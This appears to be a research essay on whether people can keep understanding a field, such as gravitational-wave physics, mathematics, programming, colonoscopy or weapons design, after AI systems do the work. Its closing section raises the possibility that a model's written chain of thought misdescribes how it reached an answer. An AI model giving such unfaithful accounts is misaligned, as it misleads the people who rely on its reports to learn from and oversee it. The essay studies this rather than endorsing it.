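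This reply does not show that every judge needs interactional expertise, because a few experts can set a standard that many other people apply. In some fields, clients set the standard themselves. Patients know whether their pain has gone, and they can count that as success without a doctor's approval. But a drug that relieves pain this week may damage the liver over ten years, and a patient would probably not connect the two. Someone has to know enough medicine to look for the damage before a trial can measure it.

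The reply does not apply to a field if outsiders can recognise success themselves, soon and often, and can see nearly everything that matters. Games and short-range weather forecasts qualify, as does mathematics once people have agreed on the statement and on why they want it proved. Some software comes close. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services proves security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for controlling who may do what, and then tests whether the working code behaves like the model. The proofs cover only the properties that someone thought to write down.

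Judging AI in gravitational-wave physics mostly still requires expertise, because nobody can see a wave pass. In 2017 telescopes saw light from a collision of neutron stars that LIGO had also detected, but most of LIGO's signals come from black holes, whose collisions usually give off no detectable light. Physicists can also secretly add a false signal to the data and see whether the people analysing it notice. A novice could test an AI system this way by counting how many false signals it found, but somebody would still have to know what a realistic signal looks like and which kinds of noise could imitate one.

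## Can talk alone give understanding of a practice?

The physicists who know what a realistic signal looks like have built or run detectors. Collins has done neither, but he and Evans hold that someone like him can understand the work just as well by talking with those who do it. If they are right, retired practitioners, or AI systems that discussed their work, might pass that understanding on after people stopped practising.

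If understanding a practice requires doing some of the work as well as talking about it, a small group of practitioners would be indispensable, and outsiders would have to join in their work.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans's main evidence comes from the imitation game, which Alan Turing adapted from a parlour game in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. In the Cardiff version, a judge from the group being studied sends written questions to two hidden people. One is a fellow member who answers naturally, and the other is a pretender who tries to answer as a member would. If the pretender has learned to talk as the group does, the judge should do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

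The first games designed to test interactional expertise began in 2004. In some, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision. In others, people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, pretended to have it. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, whereas few people spend much time with anyone who has perfect pitch. According to the summary of the 2006 paper on these games in Cardiff University's *Publications* list, judges could not distinguish the colour-blind pretenders from people with normal colour vision, but they could identify the pretenders who lacked perfect pitch. Both groups lacked the ability they claimed, so that lack alone does not explain why only one group was identified.

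The difference in exposure to talk is a plausible explanation, but the colour-blind pretenders could also draw on their own sight, since most colour-blind people see many colours and confuse only some. The reviewer in American Scientist also objected that Collins and Evans were treating normal eyesight as contributory expertise. Even a clear pass in this game would be weak evidence that talk can convey a difficult craft.

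Rodrigo Ribeiro, a co-author of the 2006 paper, later became a critic. He and F. P. A. Lima argued that the game reveals as much about the judges as about the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know, for instance, that other people wrongly assume they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can expose a pretender by asking about traffic lights. Judges with normal colour vision have seldom had to think about colour-blindness and may not know what to ask.

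Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that the judge affects the result. They reply that colour-blind judges can only have learned what other people believe about them through contact with those people, and that this knowledge is interactional expertise. They add that a pretender has to give convincing answers, however poor the questions are. Both points seem right, but a pretender who passes has shown less if the questions were easy.

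### Collins poses as a physicist

Collins then took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a different physicist answered by email. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports that seven said they could not tell which was which and two said Collins was the real physicist.

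Retellings sometimes overstate this result. Orzel (2006), in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*, writes that seven of the nine judges chose Collins. In fact only two judges chose at all. Both picked Collins, which would happen a quarter of the time if they had tossed coins. The seven who could not decide are better evidence that his answers were good. However, the organisers did not make them guess, and guesses might have revealed a slight difference that the judges were not confident enough to report.

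The rules also helped Collins. Collins and Evans explain that the organisers barred mathematical questions, asked nothing personal, such as who had supervised a player's doctorate, and edited out obvious signs of style. Removing these signs was reasonable because a sociologist may write like a sociologist and still understand the physics. The ban on mathematics matters more because Collins could not do the calculations that much of the work depends on.

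Collins has argued that physicists rely on mathematics less than people suppose. He asked some of them how fully they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they had read, and concluded that not all physicists in a field need to be accomplished mathematicians. That may be true of a field whose members can ask a colleague to check a derivation. The test still does not show whether someone with Collins's training could find a mistake in the calculations.

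### What ten years of less contact did

Collins repeated the test in 2015. By then he had been seeing much less of the physicists for about ten years, attending about one meeting a year for the last three or four. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions. One asked how a tenfold increase in laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. This time other people answered too, including three astronomers and astrophysicists from the gravitational-wave physicists' own department and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum total of 32.

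| Who answered | Average total from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average total from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Average total from two other social scientists | Total from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Three other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

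The gravitational-wave physicists gave Collins nearly as many points as they gave one another. They gave the astronomers and astrophysicists only slightly more than the social scientists. The astronomer who did best, however, had attended the group's seminars and reviewed papers in the field for years. Experience of doing physics did not make up for having spent little time talking with gravitational-wave physicists. Markers from outside the field had trouble seeing these differences. The two social scientists unfamiliar with Collins's work gave everyone between 17 and 20 points.

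These groups are tiny, and Collins designed the exercise, took part in it and marked it. The most informative result went against him. He gave the physicists low marks on a question about why a future detector should be underground, because he was sure they were wrong. The question involved gravity gradients, which are small changes in the gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors. Collins believed that they came mainly from wind changing the density of the air, and that even a shallow tunnel would reduce them. Physicists had thought so ten years earlier, but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem and that a detector would have to be much deeper to escape them.

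Collins could not tell by introspection that his knowledge was out of date. He thought a short conversation would be enough to repair such technical gaps. He was more worried that he no longer knew the people. When the first detection of a gravitational wave prompted many emails in September 2015, he kept 104 from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew 20 of them. A few years earlier, by his estimate, he would have known about 40. Without knowing who was writing, he often could not tell how seriously to take a message, and he expected this would take years to fix.

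This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how interactional expertise fades, and it suggests a slow and uneven loss. But Collins still had some contact with the field and had written two books on it in the meantime. His mistake about gravity gradients also arose because the physicists had kept learning. If all human work on detectors stopped, he would have no new human view to miss, though he could still fall behind the machines.

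### Blind people posing as sighted

Collins and Evans also tested blind people, whom they expected to fail. The pretenders had been blind since early childhood, and the judges could ask only about adult life. One judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line. The blind pretender replied that tennis players are usually badly placed to judge, because they are not standing parallel with the line. The pretender added that even a line judge could not distinguish a ball that touched the line from one that missed it by a millimetre.

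The blind players did not fail, which surprised Collins and Evans. They admit the experiment was imperfect because the players had once been able to see. The tennis answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who has felt the thickness of a coin knows how small a millimetre is and can work out the rest by ordinary reasoning.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) used another test in *The Modified Imitation Game* and got a different result. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a busy road at traffic lights, once truthfully and once as if they belonged to the other group. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth and the eighth from the age of three. Judges read or heard the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The researchers measured the judges' success by d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as judges do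 better.

Blind judges who had to spot sighted pretenders scored 0.937, which means an unbiased judge would be right about 68 per cent of the time. Arsal and colleagues had expected sighted judges to do no better than chance against blind pretenders, as in the Cardiff test, but those judges scored 0.668, or about 63 per cent. Blind judges who had to decide whether a speaker was sighted scored only 0.244, which chance could explain. The blind pretenders' accounts therefore seemed realistic to other blind people but slightly wrong to sighted people.

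This test does not overturn the Cardiff result, because the judges could not ask questions and it relied on a single imagined street. But it suggests that a lifetime among sighted people leaves some gaps in a blind person's understanding. A study of colour described in The Psychologist points the same way. Blind participants could give reasons why a carrot is orange, but they were less likely to agree about which colours go with which objects. Sighted people seldom need to tell one another what colour a carrot is. Practitioners likewise have little reason to mention what everyone in the room can see, so a person who only listens may never learn it.

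Arsal and colleagues also tested 39 sighted specialists who had spent an average of 13 years training blind people to get about safely. They scored 0.678 at spotting sighted pretenders, compared with 0.441 for ordinary sighted judges. The difference was in the expected direction but too small to rule out chance.

### Madeleine's body

According to Collins, Hubert Dreyfus thought that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level. That is hard to believe about coaching, but there is a good argument for some version of the claim. Practitioners notice and respond to things they have no words for. An imitation game cannot detect whether a player lacks this kind of understanding, because all its questions can be answered in words. A supervisor looking for a fault in a real machine might need that understanding.

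Collins usually answers that ordinary life would be inexplicable if understanding a practice required doing it. A criminologist would have to steal to understand theft, and physicists could not coordinate with colleagues whose jobs they had never done. This shows that people do not need to practise everything they understand, but not that they can do without practice altogether. Physicists who coordinate by talking have each mastered some part of the work. Collins has acknowledged that project managers also use "referred expertise", experience of one field that helps them in another.

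Collins used the case of Madeleine as his example of someone with almost no practical experience. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described her in 1985 as a woman who had been blind and severely disabled since birth but spoke fluently. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited her against Dreyfus, arguing that if Madeleine could learn about the world through conversation, a computer might do so without a human body. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) agreed that an individual can learn a language without the usual body.

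The philosopher Evan Selinger, who took Dreyfus's side, replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that she could extend what she learned from it to activities she had never tried. Ribeiro and Lima added that other people fed, washed and carried her, and that she could be hungry, complain about a bad day and thank someone for a kindness. In their view she had learned how to do things with words by taking part in life, even if she took part in less of it than most people.

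Collins and Evans were willing to accept this description, but asked how Madeleine then came to understand the parts of other people's lives that she could not share. Conversation still seems the best explanation. Collins also pointed out that Selinger's appeal to extending one's experience needs a limit. Without one, anyone who had practised anything would understand everything, and there would be no specialists.

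In 2020 Collins withdrew part of his earlier support for Lenat. Madeleine had inherited a human brain, which a computer lacks, so her case cannot show that a machine needs no body. It is also weak evidence about people, as Collins and Evans concede, because Sacks was writing for another purpose and never tested what she understood.

Much of this dispute does not matter for human supervisors, because they have bodies and nearly all of them will have cooked, driven or mended something. The question for them is whether they also need experience of the particular work, or of something close to it. If practice in a neighbouring field is enough, people could still understand a field after machines had taken it over, as long as they kept working in others. This would be harder if machines took over many fields at once.

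### Being close to the work

Ribeiro and Lima think that how well a person understands a practice depends on whether they only talk with practitioners, also watch them, or join in. Ribeiro had studied three interpreters who spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one. They needed to talk fluently about steel-making, and they learned to do so in and around the works. Ribeiro calls this "physical contiguity". He observed that Collins, too, had spent years visiting laboratories and detector sites. He and Lima concluded that there was "not a single example" of anyone acquiring interactional expertise through talk alone.

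Collins and Evans answer that being near the work is an efficient way to learn but may not be necessary. Anyone who wants to talk to experts will go where the experts are, and will see a good deal of their work while there. Ribeiro also found that trainees who were more deeply involved in practical work understood it better, but people who are more involved also hear more talk, so it is hard to tell whether the work or the talk helped them.

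Collins and Evans also doubt that looking at a gravitational-wave detector teaches anyone much. A visitor sees long concrete covers, steel tubes wrapped in insulation, and a control room full of screens, most of which Collins cannot read. For him the main benefit of visiting was meeting people. Collins and Evans mention that Francis Halzen, the director of IceCube, had never been to the South Pole, where this neutrino detector occupies a cubic kilometre of ice. They admit that the example is not decisive, since Halzen often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers built most of the equipment.

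One visit did teach Collins some physics. It was to TAMA, a detector in Tokyo whose unexplained noise many people blamed on stray light reflecting off the inside of the tubes. His host told him that this could not be the cause, because knocking or shaking a tube made no difference to the output. Later, at a conference, Gary Sanders of LIGO repeated the stray-light explanation, and Collins persuaded him that it was wrong by describing the shaken tube. Collins cannot remember whether he shook it himself, but Sanders certainly had not and relied on Collins's description.

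The story shows that someone who was not at an experiment can learn its result by being told. But Sanders already knew a great deal about running large scientific projects, which may be why one sentence was enough for him. A newcomer who had never seen an instrument malfunction might have understood the sentence without seeing why it settled the matter.

If Ribeiro and Lima are right that people need to be near the work, interactional expertise could survive the end of human practice. Supervisors could still watch machines operate a detector and handle its parts. They could not do this if the work were computation too fast to follow, and it would not be enough if understanding required them to do the work themselves.

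### A less demanding standard

Some critics want to relax the definition instead. In 2002 Collins and Evans described interactional expertise as enough expertise "to interact interestingly with participants" and to analyse their field sociologically. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, prefer this definition to any standard based on the imitation game. They value outsiders' different perspectives, which a test of sounding like an insider would tend to screen out.

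Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the game. They do want people who claim the expertise to ask themselves whether they could pass in ideal conditions and, if not, which questions they would fail on. They fear that people will otherwise use the term to justify joining technical debates without showing that they know enough.

Under the looser definition, much more would survive the end of human practice. Former physicists, historians and keen amateurs could keep having interesting conversations about detectors for generations, with one another or with AI systems. Some might ask a useful question that no specialist would have thought of. But an interesting conversation can rest on an outdated idea about gravity gradients, and supervisors would need to be able to tell when their own conversations did.

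### A test without practitioners

Everyone in these experiments learned from living practitioners. Colour-blind people live among people who see colours, blind people live among sighted people, and Collins could telephone a physicist. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether talk can convey understanding while a practice continues, but not direct evidence about what happens after it stops.

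An experiment could come closer to an answer by using a practice that is new to everyone. Researchers might build a simulated instrument that is hard to run and prone to faults, and have 40 people operate it together for six months, long enough to develop their own way of talking about it. Newcomers would then join in three groups. The first would only talk with the operators, the second would also watch them, and the third would also do a small share of the work.

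The operators would then leave, and the newcomers would lose access to the instrument. The newcomers would teach a second generation, which would teach a third. Some of the original operators would keep running a copy of the instrument elsewhere, without contact with the learners, and would return at the end as judges. They would question learners from every generation alongside a fellow operator, on any subject, and would have to decide which was the operator. Each learner would also search records of real runs for faults already known to the researchers, which would test judgement as well as fluency.

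Collins and Evans would expect that, given enough time, newcomers who only talked would do as well as those who watched, and that later generations would get worse. Ribeiro and Lima would expect the talk-only group to lag from the beginning. On Dreyfus's view, even doing a small share of the work might not make a newcomer good at finding the faults. If Goddiksen is right that people can learn a basic form of the expertise without much contact with contributory experts, the third generation should still know something useful.

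The experiment would need many more verdicts than Collins's nine judges gave. It would need about 200 independent choices per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that judges were right 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. The researchers could also let some of the third generation question an AI system that was still running the instrument. If those learners found more faults than the rest, talking with the system would have partly replaced talking with the operators.

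## Does human practice end or weaken when machines do it better?

The argument that interactional expertise lapses assumes that people stop practising once machines do the work better. They might instead carry on much as before, or keep their jobs while doing less of the work themselves. Which of these happens affects all three kinds of lapse, in which people lose the expertise, newcomers cannot acquire it, or it falls behind the frontier of the field. Machines have already overtaken people in several fields, and these provide some evidence of how people respond.

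### Chess and Go

Chess has had the longest test of whether human practice survives when machines do it better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years no human had a realistic chance against the best programs. Chess still has many professionals. According to *Chess Stats*, there were 1,866 living grandmasters, holders of the game's highest title, in August 2025, and 1,306 of them had played a rated classical game in the previous 12 months. In *Rating analytics*, Migla counted 352,234 people with a standard rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, and about half of them had played in a tournament within a year. A more recent list, chessstats.app's *Top Standard Chess Players*, had 297,286 active players, though it may define "active" differently.

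Counts of rated players are an imperfect guide to how many people play. FIDE originally rated only strong players and later added much weaker ones, so the total would have risen even if nobody new had taken up the game. The counts also miss many players. Friedel (2025), in *Chess Statistics Today*, asks why China, a chess superpower, has so few rated players. Still, these figures don't suggest that people gave up chess when computers became better at it. The active grandmasters alone far outnumber the minimum groups in the examples based on Henrich's model.

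Machines overtook people at Go in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. Lee retired in 2019, citing AI's superiority as a reason. Other professionals carried on, and Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that they now train with AI programs every day. In 2022, Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, according to Griffin's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026). *AI and the long game* reports that both Go and chess have become more popular since Lee's defeat. The claim is harder to check for Go, which has no worldwide rating list comparable to the one FIDE keeps for chess.

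People also still talk about these games. Grandmasters comment on tournaments for online audiences, usually with an engine's evaluation on the screen. The engine can show that a move was a mistake, but the commentator explains why it tempted a strong player and whether anyone could have found the better move at the board. Commentators need the game's practice language to do this, and newcomers can listen to as much of it as they like.

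Chess and Go are evidence that human expertise need not lapse when machines produce the best play, because existing players have kept their expertise and newcomers can still acquire it. Whether human talk has kept up with the best play is a separate question that depends on how much players can learn from the machines.

Games may be a misleading guide to other work, however. Spectators pay to watch people compete, just as they watch sprinters although a motorcycle is faster. Organisers ban chess engines during play, so a player cannot win by letting a machine choose the moves. Most amateurs want an opponent of about their own strength rather than one that always beats them. A game of chess also has no product that someone else could supply more cheaply.

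Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, gives some idea of what happens when engines are not banned. Its international federation lets players consult them, and most games between leading players now end in draws. Players mainly decide which positions to analyze with the engines and how far to trust the results. They still enjoy the game enough to play it, but their role is now closer to supervision.

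When people pay for a product, they usually care much less about who made it. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and a company wants software that works. If a machine does this work better and more cheaply, admiration for human skill will not keep many people employed.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics resembles a game in that many mathematicians work on problems because they enjoy it, and could go on enjoying it after machines became better at it. But universities and governments pay most of their salaries, partly for new theorems, which AI systems can now provide.

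Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of those asked, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that about 9 per cent said it had risen, and that 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10 per cent felt more motivated.

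Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) also reports that 76.3 per cent of those who answered expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track post, which can lead to a permanent job. Although 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8 per cent had decided to. Most of those who listed their uses of AI were still doing much of the mathematics themselves. They used it most often to search the literature, while 54 per cent had used it to prove particular results and 13 per cent to generate complete proofs.

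These answers do not show how many people will leave. A respondent whose chance of staying had fallen from 90 to 80 per cent would count among the 69.9 per cent. Participation was voluntary, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, and opinions may have changed since. The survey is still relevant to whether newcomers will be able to acquire the expertise, because today's graduate students would be teaching them in twenty years.

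The written answers describe how a practice language could weaken even if nobody left. One respondent needed to understand an AI-generated paper to continue with a project, but the writing was so unclear that the respondent could not work out what the main theorem meant. Someone puzzled by a paper can normally ask the people who wrote it, as Collins asked physicists about theirs. Here, none of the paper's human authors could explain the theorem, and the project had been stalled for several weeks.

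Other respondents had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work, in case a listener gave the problem to an AI system and published first. One described a visitor who heard about a research group's work in progress and later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof solving one of the group's problems. If mathematicians avoid the spoken argument that Collins and Thorne consider crucial, a newcomer could spend years in a fully staffed department and hear much less of it.

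AI may also take over the small problems that people learn from. One respondent's first paper came about because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. The respondent learned a lot from doing the calculations and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. An AI system could now do them in less time than it would take to explain them to a beginner.

Another respondent compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountains. A person could cross it safely without ever touching the valley, just as they could know that the proof was correct without knowing why. Mathematicians have always relied on proofs they did not find themselves, but the respondent pointed out that they could usually talk to someone who had worked the proof out, and that understanding spread through the community this way. Collins and Evans give much the same account of how a practice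 language works.

Some respondents were more optimistic. One noted that calculators had never stopped people from taking the time to understand problems a calculator could solve quickly. Another thought that mathematics would attract "a different crowd" and that its social side might become more important. If they are right, people will keep learning to talk about mathematics, but machines will produce most of the new results, and the talk might not keep up with those results.

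The number of papers is no longer a good measure of how much mathematics people do. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field close to mathematics. The public list of its 2027 submissions contains 1,665 papers, up from about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers feared that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

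STOC therefore requires a video with each submission. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and explain why the problem matters, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but at least one human author must appear and speak. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

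The STOC organisers no longer assume that someone who submits a good proof can talk about it, so they ask for a video as evidence. This is a fairly weak test, because authors can rehearse the video and nobody can interrupt with an awkward question. The organisers describe the new policies as experiments.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities judge mathematicians more by talks, discussions and oral examinations, which are harder to rehearse. They expect AI to change the profession without making it obsolete. They think mathematicians will compete less to be first with a result and concentrate on understanding, judgement and communication. Fluency in the practice language would then become one of the main qualifications for the job.

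Mathematicians would still have practical work under Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal. They would interpret AI-generated results, repair errors in the existing literature and put more of it into a form that computers can check. This work could reveal that something mathematicians say is false, so it might keep their language accurate. It would also require funding, and one survey respondent found it hard to imagine that anyone would pay for people to explain proofs on a large scale.

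### Programmers who direct and review

The number of people entering computing has begun to fall. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes was more than 12 per cent lower in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. Over two years, enrolment in these programmes fell by 18 per cent among undergraduates and 27 per cent among graduate students.

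If undergraduate numbers kept falling at that rate, they would halve in about seven years. But the subject had been growing unusually fast, and even half of its students would be a large community. Press reports blame AI and the loss of entry-level jobs. This is plausible, but enrolment figures cannot establish it. Graduate programmes recruit many students from abroad, so visa rules may explain some of their losses.

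Ahmad Al-Dahle, the chief technology officer of Airbnb, argued in VentureBeat that a field could disappear through many sensible economic decisions. When organisations no longer need experts for everyday work, fewer people have a reason to become experts, and eventually the last person who understands a subject retires. He thinks nobody might notice for ten years, because models trained on the experts' work would still do well on tests. He says major technology companies have halved their hiring of new graduates since 2019. Language models could not write useful programs in 2019, so AI may account for only part of that fall.

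Beginners who do find jobs may learn less from them. Matt Beane, of the University of California at Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM for its article *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that AI often helps experienced programmers work faster and better. He thinks it can also deprive younger programmers of the benefits of working alongside experts. A senior programmer who once gave a junior colleague a small task and discussed the result with them can now give the task to a machine.

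Experienced programmers are also doing a different job. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports from an Anthropic securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that the amount of code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

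Engineers may be writing more code than they used to, even if Claude writes 90 per cent of the total. If the two figures measure the same thing, the engineers' tenth of 45 times the 2024 amount is still four and a half times that amount. Claude's share would have to exceed about 98 per cent before the human part was certain to be smaller than in 2024. The increase in volume has a clearer effect on review. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day to read everything as closely. Engineers must therefore rely on automatic tests, samples or other AI systems for much of the checking.

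One respondent to the mathematicians' survey, whose research consists largely of programming, said AI had made writing code dozens or hundreds of times more efficient. But it also produced more code than they could review and settled many details in ways they would not have chosen. They sometimes found the loss of control depressing.

Engineers in this position have begun to resemble the technical managers Collins describes, such as Gary Sanders at LIGO. They have to describe what they want, question what they receive and decide whether it is good enough.

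Unlike Sanders, they did this work themselves for years before they began to supervise it. They can also still open a file and repair a fault, so their practice has shrunk without ending. But Sanders could talk to the people who built each part of the instrument, while an engineer who wants to know why Claude wrote a function in a certain way can often ask only Claude.

Programmers have given up parts of their work before. Few of them now write machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly, because programs called compilers produce it from more readable languages. Software development still kept its practice language. People continued to talk about programs at a higher level, and a few specialists still knew how compilers work. Anthropic's engineers may be making a similar move, but Claude makes design decisions that somebody has to judge, while a compiler only translates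 a program according to fixed rules.

Current engineers will therefore probably keep their interactional expertise for some time, although their knowledge of their own company's code may fall behind as Claude adds to it. Newcomers are at greater risk. Someone who joined in 2030 and never wrote a program would be a special interactional expert from the start, and could learn from former programmers only until those programmers retired.

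### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Medical researchers have measured how using AI affects doctors' skill at colonoscopy. The doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious places on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

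*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

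The doctors were still using AI with other patients, although Communications of the ACM describes the result as what happened when they suddenly lost access to the technology. They may have come to expect the system to point out growths, and looked less actively when it was off. An earlier eye-tracking experiment by other researchers fits this explanation, since people's eyes travelled less when an AI system was marking growths for them.

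Budzyń and colleagues did not assign the two periods at random. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the rate may have been falling for some other reason. Three months is also too short to rule out a seasonal effect. The review's search for direct evidence of deskilling after exposure to AI found only this study.

A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

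| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six who had done more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable difference between the first and last periods in either group. They estimated that the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp had fallen by 7 per cent, and a fall of more than 24 per cent would be hard to reconcile with the data. The Polish researchers had estimated a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. But the Norwegian trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

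Both results could be correct. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. The experienced doctors in Norway also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, the skill suffers most while doctors switch between working with AI and without it, which is how most doctors with access to AI would work.

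These studies concern people losing a visual skill they already have. Nobody tested whether the doctors could still discuss a difficult case as well as before. A doctor who missed more adenomas might talk about them just as fluently, since talking about adenomas does not involve finding them. Colleagues would then have no reason to suspect a problem unless somebody counted the adenomas found. If AI caused the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, it did so within three months, whereas Collins's knowledge of gravitational-wave physics took about ten years to become outdated.

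The doctors also still did nearly all of the work, guiding the camera, examining the bowel and removing what they found. A machine that did the whole procedure would leave them with much less practice, and neither study shows how much they would forget.

### Weapons designers after testing

Nuclear weapons designers lost more of their practice, though machines were not the cause. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. It kept its weapons and laboratories, and the designers kept their jobs, but they could no longer test a design by detonating it.

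The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They concluded that design depends on judgement as well as documented knowledge, and that people acquire this judgement through long practice alongside those who already have it. For example, designers had to judge how far to trust a computer simulation, and they had learned to do this by comparing simulations with tests. This conclusion challenges the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb, which people make because they think scientific knowledge is impersonal and cumulative and therefore survives as long as the documents do.

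After nuclear testing stopped, the laboratories would still have the documents and the simulations, but MacKenzie and Spinardi expected design judgement to fade as experienced designers retired. If no new generation acquired it, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense have been uninvented. People could develop them again, but would have to relearn much that the documents did not contain.

In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi gave a historical reason for taking this seriously. During the Second World War, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Wigner understood the physics as well as almost anyone alive, but that did not enable him to judge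 how hard the practical work would be.

It is hard to say whether the forecast has come true. The laboratories replaced testing with a large programme of simulation and other experiments and kept recruiting designers, so the work mostly changed rather than stopped. They also assess every year whether the weapons remain reliable. But the people who make these assessments belong to the community whose judgement MacKenzie and Spinardi expected to decline. They might be confident because they have kept that judgement, or because they have lost it and cannot tell. Explosive tests would be the most direct way to find out, but the laboratories no longer conduct them, which is why the question arose.

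Later scholars, such as Ritchie (2023) in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, have treated the loss of this tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. Ritchie argues that this also means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and changing how people think about the weapons. This implies that a government that keeps the institutions and continues to pay for the skills may preserve much of the knowledge, even without tests.

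The designers' case concerns both whether experts keep their expertise and whether they can pass it on to newcomers. A designer who was 30 when testing stopped turned 64 in 2026, so most of those who learned from tests have retired or soon will. Their successors learned from them, but the next designers will learn mainly from people who never took part in a test. Goddiksen would expect some of the expertise to survive in this situation, while Collins and Evans would expect it to decay. Because the work is secret, outsiders have little chance of finding out which has happened.

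The case is more favourable to human expertise than a takeover by AI would be in one respect, because the US government still needed its weapons and paid to keep a community of designers together. A company whose AI system did the work better would have less reason to pay for human experts. The case is less favourable in another respect, because when testing stopped, nobody was producing new results that the designers could use to correct their judgement. An AI system that took over a field would go on producing such results.

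## Can people learn from what AI systems say about their work?

An AI system that took over a field would keep producing new results, but people could use those results to correct their own judgement only if they understood them. To replace practitioners' talk, what the system says about its work would have to reflect how it does the work, and people would have to be able to learn from it. A system that discussed its work freely but described it wrongly would overcome both of Collins's barriers, a missing practice language and a lack of access to one, and still mislead anyone who learned from it.

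### Whether written reasoning reflects the work

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a practitioner's working notes, and someone trying to learn from a model might read it that way. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions what led the model to its answer.

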